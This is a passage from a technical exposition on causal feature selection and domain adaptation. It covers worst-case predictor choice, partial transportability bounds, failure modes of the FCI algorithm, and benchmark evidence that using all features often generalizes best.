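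The paper proves a general version for linear models without unmeasured common causes. When variables shift by an added amount of size t, the errors of unstable sets grow as t², while those of stable sets do not change. About (log N)/t² labels are then enough to do at least as well as the worst stable set in the collection, provided this number is above the minimum. More causal knowledge improves the result by removing poor stable sets from the collection.

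The first experiment on real data used sensor readings from a light tunnel, a laboratory device whose causal structure is known. The experiment had three source environments and a strong intervention in the target. The pooled source model had the highest error, followed by anchor regression, which protects against shifts of limited size, and then invariant causal prediction. The adaptive procedure had low error with few labels and beat the obvious selection method with more labels. Its settings came from an estimate of the noise variance and might not meet the theorem's conditions.

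In the second experiment, on the expression of ten genes, no feature set passed the invariance test, so the candidates were all 512 subsets of the nine genes other than the target. This experiment therefore tests the selection procedure and not the value of causal knowledge.

Target labels are useful even without a graph. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* builds on a method by Hanneke and Kpotufe that requires no causal assumptions and is guaranteed to do roughly as well as the better of the source model and a regression fitted to the target. In the table at the start of this section, that would be enough if X1 causes Y. If α has fallen to −4, the source model fails and the analyst would need enough target labels to fit a new one, whereas {X3} and the interventional predictor are ready to use. The theorem covers only regressions on feature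 sets, but aggregation works for any fixed list of predictors, so the analyst could include the interventional predictor.

### Minimising the worst case

Without target labels, an analyst may prefer the predictor whose largest possible error is smallest. Among the three in the table, the interventional predictor has the smallest worst error, at 0.40, compared with 0.80 for all features and 1.41 for {X3}. The choice depends on which shifts she considers possible. If the variance of X1 could rise above 2.2, the interventional predictor's worst error would exceed 0.80 and she would choose the predictor that uses all features. With no limit on the shifts, each predictor has an unbounded error in at least one graph.

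A similar choice arises even when the graph is known. I-SPEC and its predecessor, the method of *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, may find many stable predictors, and both pick the one with the lowest error on held-out source data. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) instead looks for the stable predictor with the smallest worst-case error across environments. The predictors it compares all treat the mutable variables as set by intervention, and they differ in which of the remaining features, called stable variables, they use.

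One would expect the predictor that uses every stable variable to win, since it discards no stable information. Liu and colleagues prove that it can lose to one that uses none. A small example shows how. Suppose 10 per cent of patients have an infection. Without a certain drug, all infected patients have a fever, and so do 10 per cent of the others. The drug removes fever in everyone. Doctors may prescribe it because of the infection, and their habits vary, so the graph is

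infection → drug → fever ← infection

with the drug mutable. The interventional predictor that uses fever gives an untreated patient with a fever a risk of 53 per cent and one without a fever a risk of zero. It gives every treated patient 10 per cent, since the drug hides the symptom.

| How doctors prescribe | Error using fever | Error of the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| To half the patients, at random | 0.069 | 0.09 |
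| To infected patients only | 0.106 | 0.09 |

In the second hospital, the drug perfectly indicates infection, but the predictor is designed to ignore this. It assigns every infected patient a 10 per cent risk and still raises false alarms about untreated patients with a fever. Although its formula is as stable as before, its error is larger than if it had ignored fever.

#### A graphical condition and a search for the worst environment

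Liu and colleagues give a condition under which this cannot happen. The full set of stable variables has the smallest worst-case error if Y has no arrow into any other variable downstream of the mutable variables it directly affects. The fever example violates this condition because infection directly causes fever, which is downstream of the drug.

They also show that the condition holds exactly when the interventional distribution reduces to an ordinary conditional distribution of Y given some features. When it does, one can construct an environment in which every other feature is useless, so no other predictor does better in the worst case. That construction generally fails when the intervention remains in the formula.

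If the condition fails, the analyst has to compare worst cases. The mutable mechanisms could change in any way, but by the central theorem, the search can be limited to environments where the mutable variables are a fixed function of their direct causes, because one of them is always a worst case. An example is an environment where doctors give the drug to exactly those with an infection. Liu and colleagues therefore train a neural network to represent that function and adjust it until the predictor's error is as large as possible. They repeat this for each candidate predictor and keep the one with the smallest maximum error.

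Many candidate sets of variables give the same predictor. Two sets give identical predictions if, once the variables they share are known, their other variables add no information about Y under the intervention, so one calculation covers both. An algorithm can group the equivalent sets using any graph that is Markov equivalent to the true one, so this step doesn't require learning more edge directions.

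The rest of the method also assumes that there are no unmeasured common causes and that each mutable mechanism differs between at least two training environments. Neither assumption holds for an analyst who has data only from α = 4, so she could not use the method to determine whether X1 causes Y.

#### Results on Alzheimer's disease

The main application predicts a questionnaire score for the severity of Alzheimer's disease from brain measurements and patient characteristics. The environments are seven age groups, four for training and three for deployment. The table gives the largest error in any deployment environment. The graphical condition holds in the first simulation but not in the second.

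| Method | Simulation 1 | Simulation 2 | Alzheimer's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression on all features | 1.336 | 1.861 | 1.399 |
| Interventional, chosen by validation error | 0.926 | 1.101 | 1.069 |
| Interventional, chosen by estimated worst case | 0.926 | 1.079 | 0.890 |

The two selection rules agree in the first simulation, as the theory predicts, and barely differ in the second. But on the Alzheimer's data, ranking the candidates by validation error put them in roughly the wrong order for worst-case error, which is a reason to doubt the last step of I-SPEC. This evidence is limited, since it comes from three random splits of 757 patient records, and two of the age groups have only 27 and 42 records. Grouping equivalent sets reduced the search from about 33.5 million subsets to 25,307 and the estimated computing time from 6.4 years to 42 hours.

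### Bounding an error that the data do not determine

Before choosing a predictor, an analyst may want to know how large its error could be in the target domain. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2024), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, compute the largest error consistent with the source data and a graph showing which mechanisms may differ in the target. A quantity is partially transportable if the source data and the graph yield an upper limit on it.

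In the aspirin example, the analyst can calculate the worst-case error by hand. The interventional predictor has an error of 0.075 at a hospital where nobody takes aspirin. The analyst cannot tell from the records how closely the unmeasured common cause tracks cancer, so the worst case consistent with them is a hospital where all the cancer patients and nobody else take aspirin. The error there is 0.089. Predicting the base rate gives an error of 0.09 at every hospital, so the analyst can be sure that the interventional predictor always does better, though only slightly in the worst case.

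For larger problems with discrete variables, the method replaces the unknown unmeasured causes with response types. If X and Y are binary and X may affect Y, each patient belongs to one of four types: Y is always 0, always 1, equal to X, or the opposite of X. Every possible model of the two variables corresponds to a joint distribution of these types and the values of X. A computer then searches for the distribution that makes the target error largest. The model must reproduce the source data, and environments that share a mechanism must have the same distribution of its types. Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that the resulting limit is tight, so no smaller limit would be valid. They also give a neural-network version for bigger systems and an algorithm that repeatedly retrains a classifier against the worst environments found so far.

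In one simulation, a classifier that used ten causes of Y and an unstable feature had error rates of 1 and 4 per cent in the sources but 90 per cent in the worst target. A classifier that used only the ten causes had an error rate of 20 per cent everywhere. One that used a single effect of Y with a fixed mechanism had the lowest worst-case error rate, about 5 per cent.

The other main test used images of digits whose colour correlates with the label in the sources but may not in the target. Ordinary training had a worst-case error of about 95 per cent. Invariant risk minimization, a popular method that looks for features with a constant relation to Y, had about 65 per cent. The retraining algorithm reached 25 per cent, the best possible. Jalaldoust and colleagues point out that the comparison is uneven because only their algorithm receives the graph.

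#### Bounds over a class of graphs

Their theorems assume the graph is known. An analyst with a class of possible graphs could compute the bound for each one and use the largest, which is valid if the true graph is in the class but may not be informative. Suppose X and Y are binary, each is 1 for half the patients, they are equal for 90 per cent of patients in the source, and the mechanism of X may change in any way.

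| Edges between X and Y | Largest error of predicting Y = X | Largest error of always predicting 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y only | 10% | 90% |
| X ↔ Y only | 100% | 50% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

The last row covers the other two, because an arrow or a common cause may have no effect. The analyst therefore needs only one calculation for an edge X ∘→ Y, but that calculation puts no useful limit on either rule, and tossing a coin has a better guarantee. If the edge's direction is unknown, no acyclic graph can contain both directions, so the analyst has to do a separate calculation for each. The number of calculations grows rapidly with the number of such edges.

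*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* studies how to choose actions by experiment. It develops separate extensions for partial ancestral graphs and for partial transportability. Given a partial ancestral graph, which represents a class of possible graphs, its algorithm keeps every set of interventions that might be best in at least one of them. This is the same strategy as keeping a candidate feature set for every possible graph.

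Bounds become more informative if the analyst limits the size of the shift or learns more about the graph. If she learns enough to rule out one of the two edges, the case in the bottom row of the table reduces to one of the cases above it.

### Paying for an orientation

The table at the start of this section also shows how much learning an edge's orientation can reduce expected error. Suppose the analyst considers X1 → Y and X1 ↔ Y equally likely and expects the corresponding change. Her best choice is the interventional predictor, with an expected error of 0.27. If she learned which edge is correct, she could switch to the predictor that uses all features when X1 causes Y, and the expected error would fall to 0.07.

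An expert who is right four times in five would bring it down to 0.18. An opinion is useful only if it could change the choice, so an expert who is right three times in five would not help. Even if he said that X1 causes Y, the probability that it does would rise only to 0.6, below the 0.64 at which she should switch.

The expert's most useful answer is that X1 does not cause Y, because "X1 causes Y" alone does not make any set stable. Subbaswamy and Saria note that the version of FCI in Tetrad, a causal discovery program, accepts prior knowledge such as the rule that no measured variable causes E. An analyst can enter the expert's answer the same way, as a forbidden arrow, and run the algorithm to find what it implies for the other edges.

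#### Choosing the next environment

The alternative is to collect labelled data from another environment. Which one helps depends on the mechanisms that differ there.

| Mechanism that differs | What the new data settle |
|---|---|
| X1 only | The circle at X1 |
| X3 only | The circle at X3, which makes no difference to the choice |
| X2 only | Neither circle |
| X1 and Y | Neither circle |

A hospital with a single changed policy that acts on X1 is better than one that differs in many ways (the last row), even though the latter may seem the most informative. A hospital with many differences can leave the edge between X1 and Y unoriented, as the single label for the ban and the school programme did in the games example.

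The number of labelled patients needed also depends on the size of the change. If X1 causes Y, raising the variance of X1 from 0.17 to 0.26 raises the variance of Y from 0.26 to 0.39. A standard comparison of variances needs roughly 200 labelled patients per environment to detect that increase four times in five. If the variance of X1 rises to 1, roughly a dozen per environment are enough. A small change is particularly misleading because failing to detect a difference in Y looks like evidence for X1 ↔ Y.

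Unlabelled records can help her choose a hospital before she pays for labels, since they show how the distribution of X1 differs between hospitals, but they can also mislead her. At α = −4, the variance of X1 is 0.17, the same as at α = 4, so X1 on its own looks unchanged. The slope of X2 on X1 does change, from −0.76 to −1.24, but FCI would still find E independent of X1 and delete the edge between them. Without that edge, it cannot use E to orient X1 ↔ Y. A hospital with α = 8 would be a better choice.

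If the analyst can get labels from the hospital where she will use the model, collecting a few is usually a more direct way to choose a predictor than orienting the edge between X1 and Y. Orienting the edge is more useful when she has to supply a model to many hospitals, or to hospitals she cannot sample in advance, because the knowledge that X1 does not cause Y applies to every environment with the same graph.

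## How the procedure fails and how to check it

Every guarantee so far assumes a correct graph, but an analyst has only the graph her tests produced. Some test errors are harmless, but others lead her to certify a feature set that will fail at the next hospital.

### When a test finds no difference

FCI deletes an edge when a test detects no dependence between its two ends, which can happen because none exists or because the sample is too small. Suppose the two source hospitals in the four-variable example have α = 4 and α = 4.4, with 100 labelled patients each. In a regression of Y on X1 and X3, the true coefficient of X1 is 1.18 at the first hospital and 1.08 at the second, so {X1, X3} is unstable. The difference between the two estimates has a standard error of about 0.05, so a test at the 5 per cent level detects the change in only 48 per cent of studies. In the rest, the analyst has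 no evidence against {X1, X3} and will probably choose it, because its error at the source hospitals is about 0.02, compared with 0.26 for {X3}. At a hospital with α = −5, the error of {X1, X3} would be 1.15.

With about 220 patients per hospital, the test would detect the change 80 per cent of the time. A stricter significance level makes a miss more likely. Subbaswamy and Saria used the 1 per cent level in their hospital study, where the sample was large, but here it would cut the detection rate from 48 to 25 per cent. Repeated testing also makes the procedure more likely to remove a real edge, because it keeps an edge only if every test of that edge detects the dependence. With five independent tests that each have a 90 per cent chance of detecting the dependence, it keeps a real edge 59 per cent of the time.

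A confidence interval is more informative than a result of "no difference". If the two estimated coefficients were equal, the interval for their difference would run from −0.10 to 0.10, which doesn't exclude the true difference. The analyst can decide in advance the largest difference she would tolerate, and accept a set only if the whole interval is within that limit. But even a narrow interval describes only the source hospitals. Changing α from 4 to 4.4 barely alters the coefficient, but changing it to −5 reverses the coefficient's sign.

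### A test of the wrong property

More data would not help if the test cannot detect the kind of change that occurred. Changing α from 4 to 8 alters the variance of X1 but not its mean, so a partial-correlation test finds E unrelated to every other variable, whatever it conditions on. FCI then leaves E without any edges, and the rest of the graph is the one learned from a single environment.

The result depends on how the analyst uses the graph. If she treats only the possible children of E as mutable, no variable qualifies and every feature set looks stable. She then picks the regression on all features, which has the lowest validation error, but its error at α = −5 is 0.57. If she instead declares X1 mutable from prior knowledge, Zhang's criterion rejects all eight feature sets because of the circle at X1, so she has no predictor but avoids certifying a bad one.

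The following tests compare X1 between the two hospitals. The sample sizes are approximate and give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change.

| Test | Patients needed per hospital | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Compare means (correlation with E) | No number is enough | Misses changes in variance |
| Compare variances | 20 | Unreliable if X1 is far from normal |
| Correlate E with the square of X1 | 30 | Misses changes in shape alone |
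| Compare whole distributions (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) | More than 100 | Needs more data to detect the same change |

In the hospital study, Subbaswamy and Saria used the degenerate Gaussian test, which recodes each category as a column of zeros and ones and then treats all columns as jointly normal. Under that model every dependence is a correlation, so the test would miss the shift in their four-variable simulation.

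FCI also needs tests that condition on other variables, and these are harder to make flexible. One approach is the conditional randomization test. To test whether X is independent of Y given Z, we estimate the distribution of X given Z and draw many artificial copies of the X column from it without using Y. The test rejects independence if the real column is more strongly related to Y than nearly all the copies are.

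A poor estimate of the distribution of X given Z can produce false dependences. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Domain-Adapted Diffusion Models for Conditional Independence Testing* that the known bound on extra false rejections is proportional to the sample size n times the estimation error. The bound vanishes only if the error shrinks faster than 1/n, but even with simple parametric estimators it usually shrinks only at a rate of 1/√n. The test may do better than the bound suggests. To improve the estimate, they borrow data from other environments. This works if the distribution of X given Z is similar in those environments, which is a problem for an analyst who is running the test to find out whether environments differ.

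Before relying on any test, the analyst can simulate data with the shift she is worried about, at her own sample size, and count how often the test detects it. If the hospitals are known to differ but the context variable ends up with no edges, she has reason to suspect the test.

### Paths that almost cancel

In the four-variable example, Y raises X2 directly, but Y also tends to be high when X1 is high, and X1 lowers X2. The covariance of Y and X2 is 0.0525 − 0.05α, which is zero at α = 1.05. At a hospital with α = 1, their correlation is only 0.03. With 1,000 patients, a test at the 5 per cent level fails to detect this correlation about four times in five.

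Suppose FCI misses it and gets everything else right. It deletes the edge between Y and X2 and stores the empty set. Since X1 lies between Y and X2 and is not in that set, FCI makes X1 a collider, which gives

X3 ∘→ Y ↔ X1 ←∘ X2.

The arrowhead at X1 on its edge with Y is correct, though FCI placed it there for the wrong reason. But X1 now appears to affect nothing, so when X1 is mutable, {X2, X3} passes Zhang's criterion even though it is unstable. The damage is small here because X2 predicts almost nothing when its correlation with Y is near zero, so it gets a small coefficient. At α = 8, the regression's error is 0.33 instead of 0.26.

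Near-cancellation is hard to see in one dataset, because a weak correlation can come from either a weak effect or two strong effects that nearly cancel. Rerunning FCI at several significance levels shows which edges are borderline. A second environment is more informative, since the effects usually no longer cancel if either path changes. For example, at α = 4 the correlation between Y and X2 is −0.87.

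### How one wrong collider spreads

Now suppose that X1 does cause Y, as in the twin model. The variance of X1 is 0.17 at one hospital and 0.26 at the other, with 100 labelled patients at each. A comparison of variances detects the change in X1 in 56 per cent of studies and the resulting change in Y in 49 per cent. In roughly one study in ten, it finds the first and misses the second. If the other tests give correct answers, FCI then goes wrong as follows:

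1. It finds no dependence between E and Y, deletes their edge and stores the empty set.
2. X1 lies between E and Y but is not in the stored set, so FCI makes X1 a collider and puts an arrowhead at X1 on its edge with Y.
3. That edge already has an arrowhead at Y, because X1 and X3 are independent. The edge becomes X1 ↔ Y.
4. With X1 mutable, Zhang's criterion excludes X1 and X2 and certifies {X3}.

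The result is the same graph that FCI correctly learned for the original model, but here every conclusion about stability is backwards. The regression on {X3} fails when the variance of X1 rises, and the analyst has rejected the regression on all features, which would have stayed accurate.

Checking every stored separating set against the finished graph would reveal a conflict, though it would not show which test was wrong. FCI also found that E and X2 are independent given X1, which is true in the twin model. But in the graph it drew, conditioning on X1 opens the path E → X1 ↔ Y → X2, so E and X2 should be dependent given X1.

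A more cautious version of FCI tests many possible separating sets before marking a collider. Here both the empty set and {X1} appear to separate E from Y, though only {X1} does. Because one set contains X1 and the other does not, the cautious version leaves the circle at X1. No feature set then passes, so the analyst knows she needs more data.

FCI can make the opposite mistake in the original model, where X1 ↔ Y. If Y differs between the hospitals by chance, and the test of E and Y given X1 then misses a real dependence, FCI stores {X1} as their separating set. It then concludes that X1 causes Y and certifies {X1, X3}.

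### Shifts that the training data cannot show

A correct graph does not help if the new environment changes something outside the declared list. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) describes a common way for this to happen, which is that some causes of Y are unmeasured. If their distribution given the measured causes changes, the distribution of Y given the measured causes changes too, even if the distribution of Y given all its causes is the same everywhere.

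In the four-variable example, suppose the average of U rises by 0.05 at a new hospital, perhaps because more patients smoke. Y then rises by 0.25 on average among patients with the same X3. With about 33 labelled patients, the analyst would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this. She could also use unlabelled patients, because X1 + X2 equals 0.2·Y plus noise and so rises by 0.05 on average. She would need about 64 of them and would have to assume that the mechanism of X2 had not changed. If Y had no recorded effects, she could detect the change only with labels.

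A change in a mechanism other than Y's often shows up in unlabelled data. If α is the only thing that changes, the slope of X2 on X1 must lie between −1.5 and −0.5, whatever α is. If the effect of X1 on X2 has also weakened from −1 to −0.5, the slope at α = 8 is −0.38, which is outside that range. She can then stop using the interventional predictor, which relies on the mechanism of X2, before any outcomes arrive. Something else could still have changed even if the slope is inside the range.

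### Checking the learned graph

Resampling shows how much a certificate depends on chance. The analyst draws patients with replacement from each source hospital, repeats the whole procedure from FCI onwards, and counts how often each feature set passes. A set that passes in only half the runs is a poor choice for deployment. But the share of runs a set passes is not the probability that it is stable. If the observed difference between two coefficients is one standard error, the test accepts the set in about 83 per cent of the resamples, even if the difference is real. A test that cannot detect changes in variance will also certify the same wrong set in every resample.

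She can also leave out one source environment at a time, learn the graph and fit the predictor on the others, and measure the error on the one left out. This check is weak when the environments are alike, because it then favours unstable predictors. If she trains at α = 4 and α = 8 and holds out α = 6, the regression on all features has an error of 0.019, far below the 0.26 for {X3}, but at α = −5 {X3} has the lower error.

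A third check is to run the discovery algorithm on overlapping sets of variables and see whether the graphs agree. In the wrong-collider case, she could leave out Y. If X1 ↔ Y → X2 were correct, X1 and X2 would then share an unmeasured cause, and FCI should find an edge between E and X2. It finds none, because X1 separates E from X2 in the data. Since this run doesn't use Y, she can include unlabelled patients.

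*Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (Orchard, Faller and Janzing, 2026) reviews published versions of this idea. One compares graphs from different subsets of the variables. Another uses models learned on subsets to predict dependencies between variables that were never in the same subset. Neither directly gives a valid statistical test. A permutation method does, but its null hypothesis is a random baseline, so passing the test shows only that a graph does better than chance.

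#### Using one abnormal case

Orchard and colleagues propose tests of the hypothesis that a given graph is the true one, and these need only a single outlier. They treat the outlier as a case in which the mechanism of one or more variables, the root causes, has broken while all the others work normally. For every variable except the root causes, the analyst calculates the probability of a value at least as extreme as the one observed, given the variable's parents in the candidate graph. If the graph is right, these probabilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If S is the sum of their negative logarithms and L is the number of variables, the p-value is

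```
p = e^(−S) · (1 + S + S²/2! + … + S^(L−1)/(L−1)!)
```

For three variables with probabilities 0.5, 0.001 and 0.3, S is 8.8 and p is 0.007. Another version uses only the smallest probability and gives a p of 0.003.

Such a case could settle whether X1 causes Y. Suppose a pharmacy error gives one patient X1 = 2, nearly five times its usual standard deviation at α = 4. The twin model, in which X1 causes Y, predicts Y = 2.35 with a standard deviation of 0.16. If Y is near zero, the analyst can reject the twin model's graph from this one patient.

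The tests require the analyst to know the root causes, or at least an upper limit on their number. She must not pick the patient because the values look strange and then test on those same values, so the pharmacy should have reported the error independently. The candidate graph cannot contain unmeasured common causes, so she can test X1 → Y this way but not X1 ↔ Y. Estimating probabilities given many parents is difficult, and the version of the tests that avoids it assumes the graph has no loops, even ignoring the direction of the arrows. Orchard and colleagues prove that the tests limit false rejections and have power against a broad class of wrong graphs, but a graph that passes may still be wrong.

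### Sixteen prediction tasks

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) is the largest test of causal feature selection on real tabular data. It covers 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several domains. For each task, Nastl and Hardt used published research and expert advice to choose features that almost certainly affect the target. They also made a larger set of "arguably causal" features, which includes plausible causes and features that may both affect the target and be affected by it. They trained many kinds of model on each set, tuned them on the training domains, and measured accuracy in a new domain. The main results are based on about 42,000 models.

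In the diabetes task, for example, the domains are patients grouped by race. The four causal features are sex, education, former smoking and marital status. Obesity and diet are among the 17 arguably causal features, because people may change their habits after a diagnosis. Six of the 25 features, including hypertension and heart disease, are effects of diabetes.

| Finding | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All features gave the best accuracy in both old and new domains, up to error bars | 16 of 16 |
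| Arguably causal features did at least as well as causal ones, up to error bars | 16 of 16 |
| Models with causal features often did little more than predict the commoner class | 7 of 16 |
| Accuracy fell significantly less with all features than with causal ones | 7 of 16 |
| Adding effects of the target improved accuracy in the new domain | 5 of 5 |
| Invariant risk minimization and similar methods beat the arguably causal features | 0 of 8 |

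Accuracy fell less with causal features than with all features in only one task, hospital mortality, where the model predicted the more common class. That prediction is perfectly stable but doesn't help a doctor. The conservative selection was also very small in some tasks, containing 5 of 7,491 features for hospital mortality.

Nastl and Hardt checked whether a misclassified feature could explain the results by removing causal features one at a time, adding other features to the arguably causal set, and trying 500 random feature subsets per task. Almost none of these feature sets beat using all features. The exception was in a task about whether a student answers a question correctly, where models did better in the new domain without the feature for the skill being tested. That skill clearly affects the answer, so the exception is not evidence for using only causal features.

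### Why using every feature won

Nastl and Hardt doubt that common datasets meet the theory's assumptions, though they do not dispute the theory itself. They note that if domains are positive reweightings of one another, differing only in how common each combination of feature values is, the best classifier in one is also the best in the others. The full feature set is then a stable set, and discarding features can only lose information.

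*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) examined three of the tasks with the largest gaps. Many features that Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, were among those whose relation to the target changed most between domains. For many of the other features, that relation hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues infer that some labels were wrong or that unmeasured variables affected both features and target. In either case, the sets labelled causal were probably not stable across domains.

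They also simulated data in which the target depends on one causal feature and several others, with the coefficients of the others multiplied by s. When s was 1 in training and −1 in the new domain, the model with only the causal feature predicted better than the model with all the features. When s was 1 in both, the model with all the features predicted better. If the causal feature is independent of the others and s = 1 in training, dropping the others improves prediction only when s is below 1/2 in the new domain. The simulation shows the value of discarding unstable features, but it shows little about causation, because its equation, read as a causal model, makes all the features causes of the target, and the shift changes the target's own mechanism.

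Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, attribute the results to changes in unmeasured common causes. Such a change can alter the distributions of the features and the target, and the relation between them, all at once, so there may be no useful invariant relation to find. Features that carry information about the unmeasured cause or the target then improve predictions even if they do not cause the target. For example, if α is 8 in the hospital where the average of U rises by 0.05, the error of {X3} rises from 0.26 to 0.32. The error of the regression on all features (fitted at α = 4 and α = 8) stays at about 0.02 because X1 and X2 reflect the change in U.

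These explanations are compatible, and *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* adds that the available sources usually do not determine which feature set is invariant. Each explanation also implies that causal selection should help when a strong relation between a feature and the target changes a great deal. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues found some evidence of this in gene-expression data, using problems chosen because experimenters had intervened on a gene that was strongly correlated with the target but did not cause it. Feature sets chosen by an invariance test led to less severe errors than pooling all the data. But a predictor that ignored every feature also did comparatively well, so much of the benefit may have come from not using the misleading gene.

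### What the benchmarks leave untested

Nastl and Hardt tested features that people believed to be causes. A stable set can leave out causes of the target and include its effects, so their result does not show how a set certified from a learned PAG would perform.

They ran discovery algorithms only to find causes of the target, and FCI returned any in just 1 of 14 tasks. Such algorithms may recover little from these data, but it can still be possible to find a stable set when no causes are found. In the pooled PAG of the four-variable example, no feature is a definite cause of Y, because the edge from X3 has a circle at X3. Zhang's criterion nevertheless certifies {X3}, and CIDP finds a better interventional predictor.

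Later work has not filled the gap. *CAFE* (2026) uses approximate causal structure to guide the construction of new features. On US census data, with shifts between states and from 2014 to 2018, its models kept 91.4 to 95.2 per cent of their original performance. In two of the three shifts, a competing correlation-based method did worse than the raw features. These results suggest that rough causal information can be useful, but *CAFE* provides no guarantees, and nobody knows whether those shifts left the relevant mechanisms intact.

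*Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (2026) looks for feature sets with a low average loss that varies little between environments, and reports better predictions under shift on real tabular data. However, the loss can vary between environments even when the relation is stable. In the wound infection example, two hospitals had the same relation but different average errors because one had more diabetic patients.

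A direct test would learn a PAG from several training domains, certify feature sets and interventional predictors, and compare their performance with that of an all-feature model on a domain not used to learn the graph. It should also count the tasks in which the procedure abstains. Only 8 of Nastl and Hardt's 16 tasks have at least two training domains with enough data. Nastl and Hardt suggest two other problems where causal methods may do better: predicting pneumonia deaths outside the hospital, and predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinical information system. In both, someone can name the mechanism that changes, as Zhang's criterion requires.
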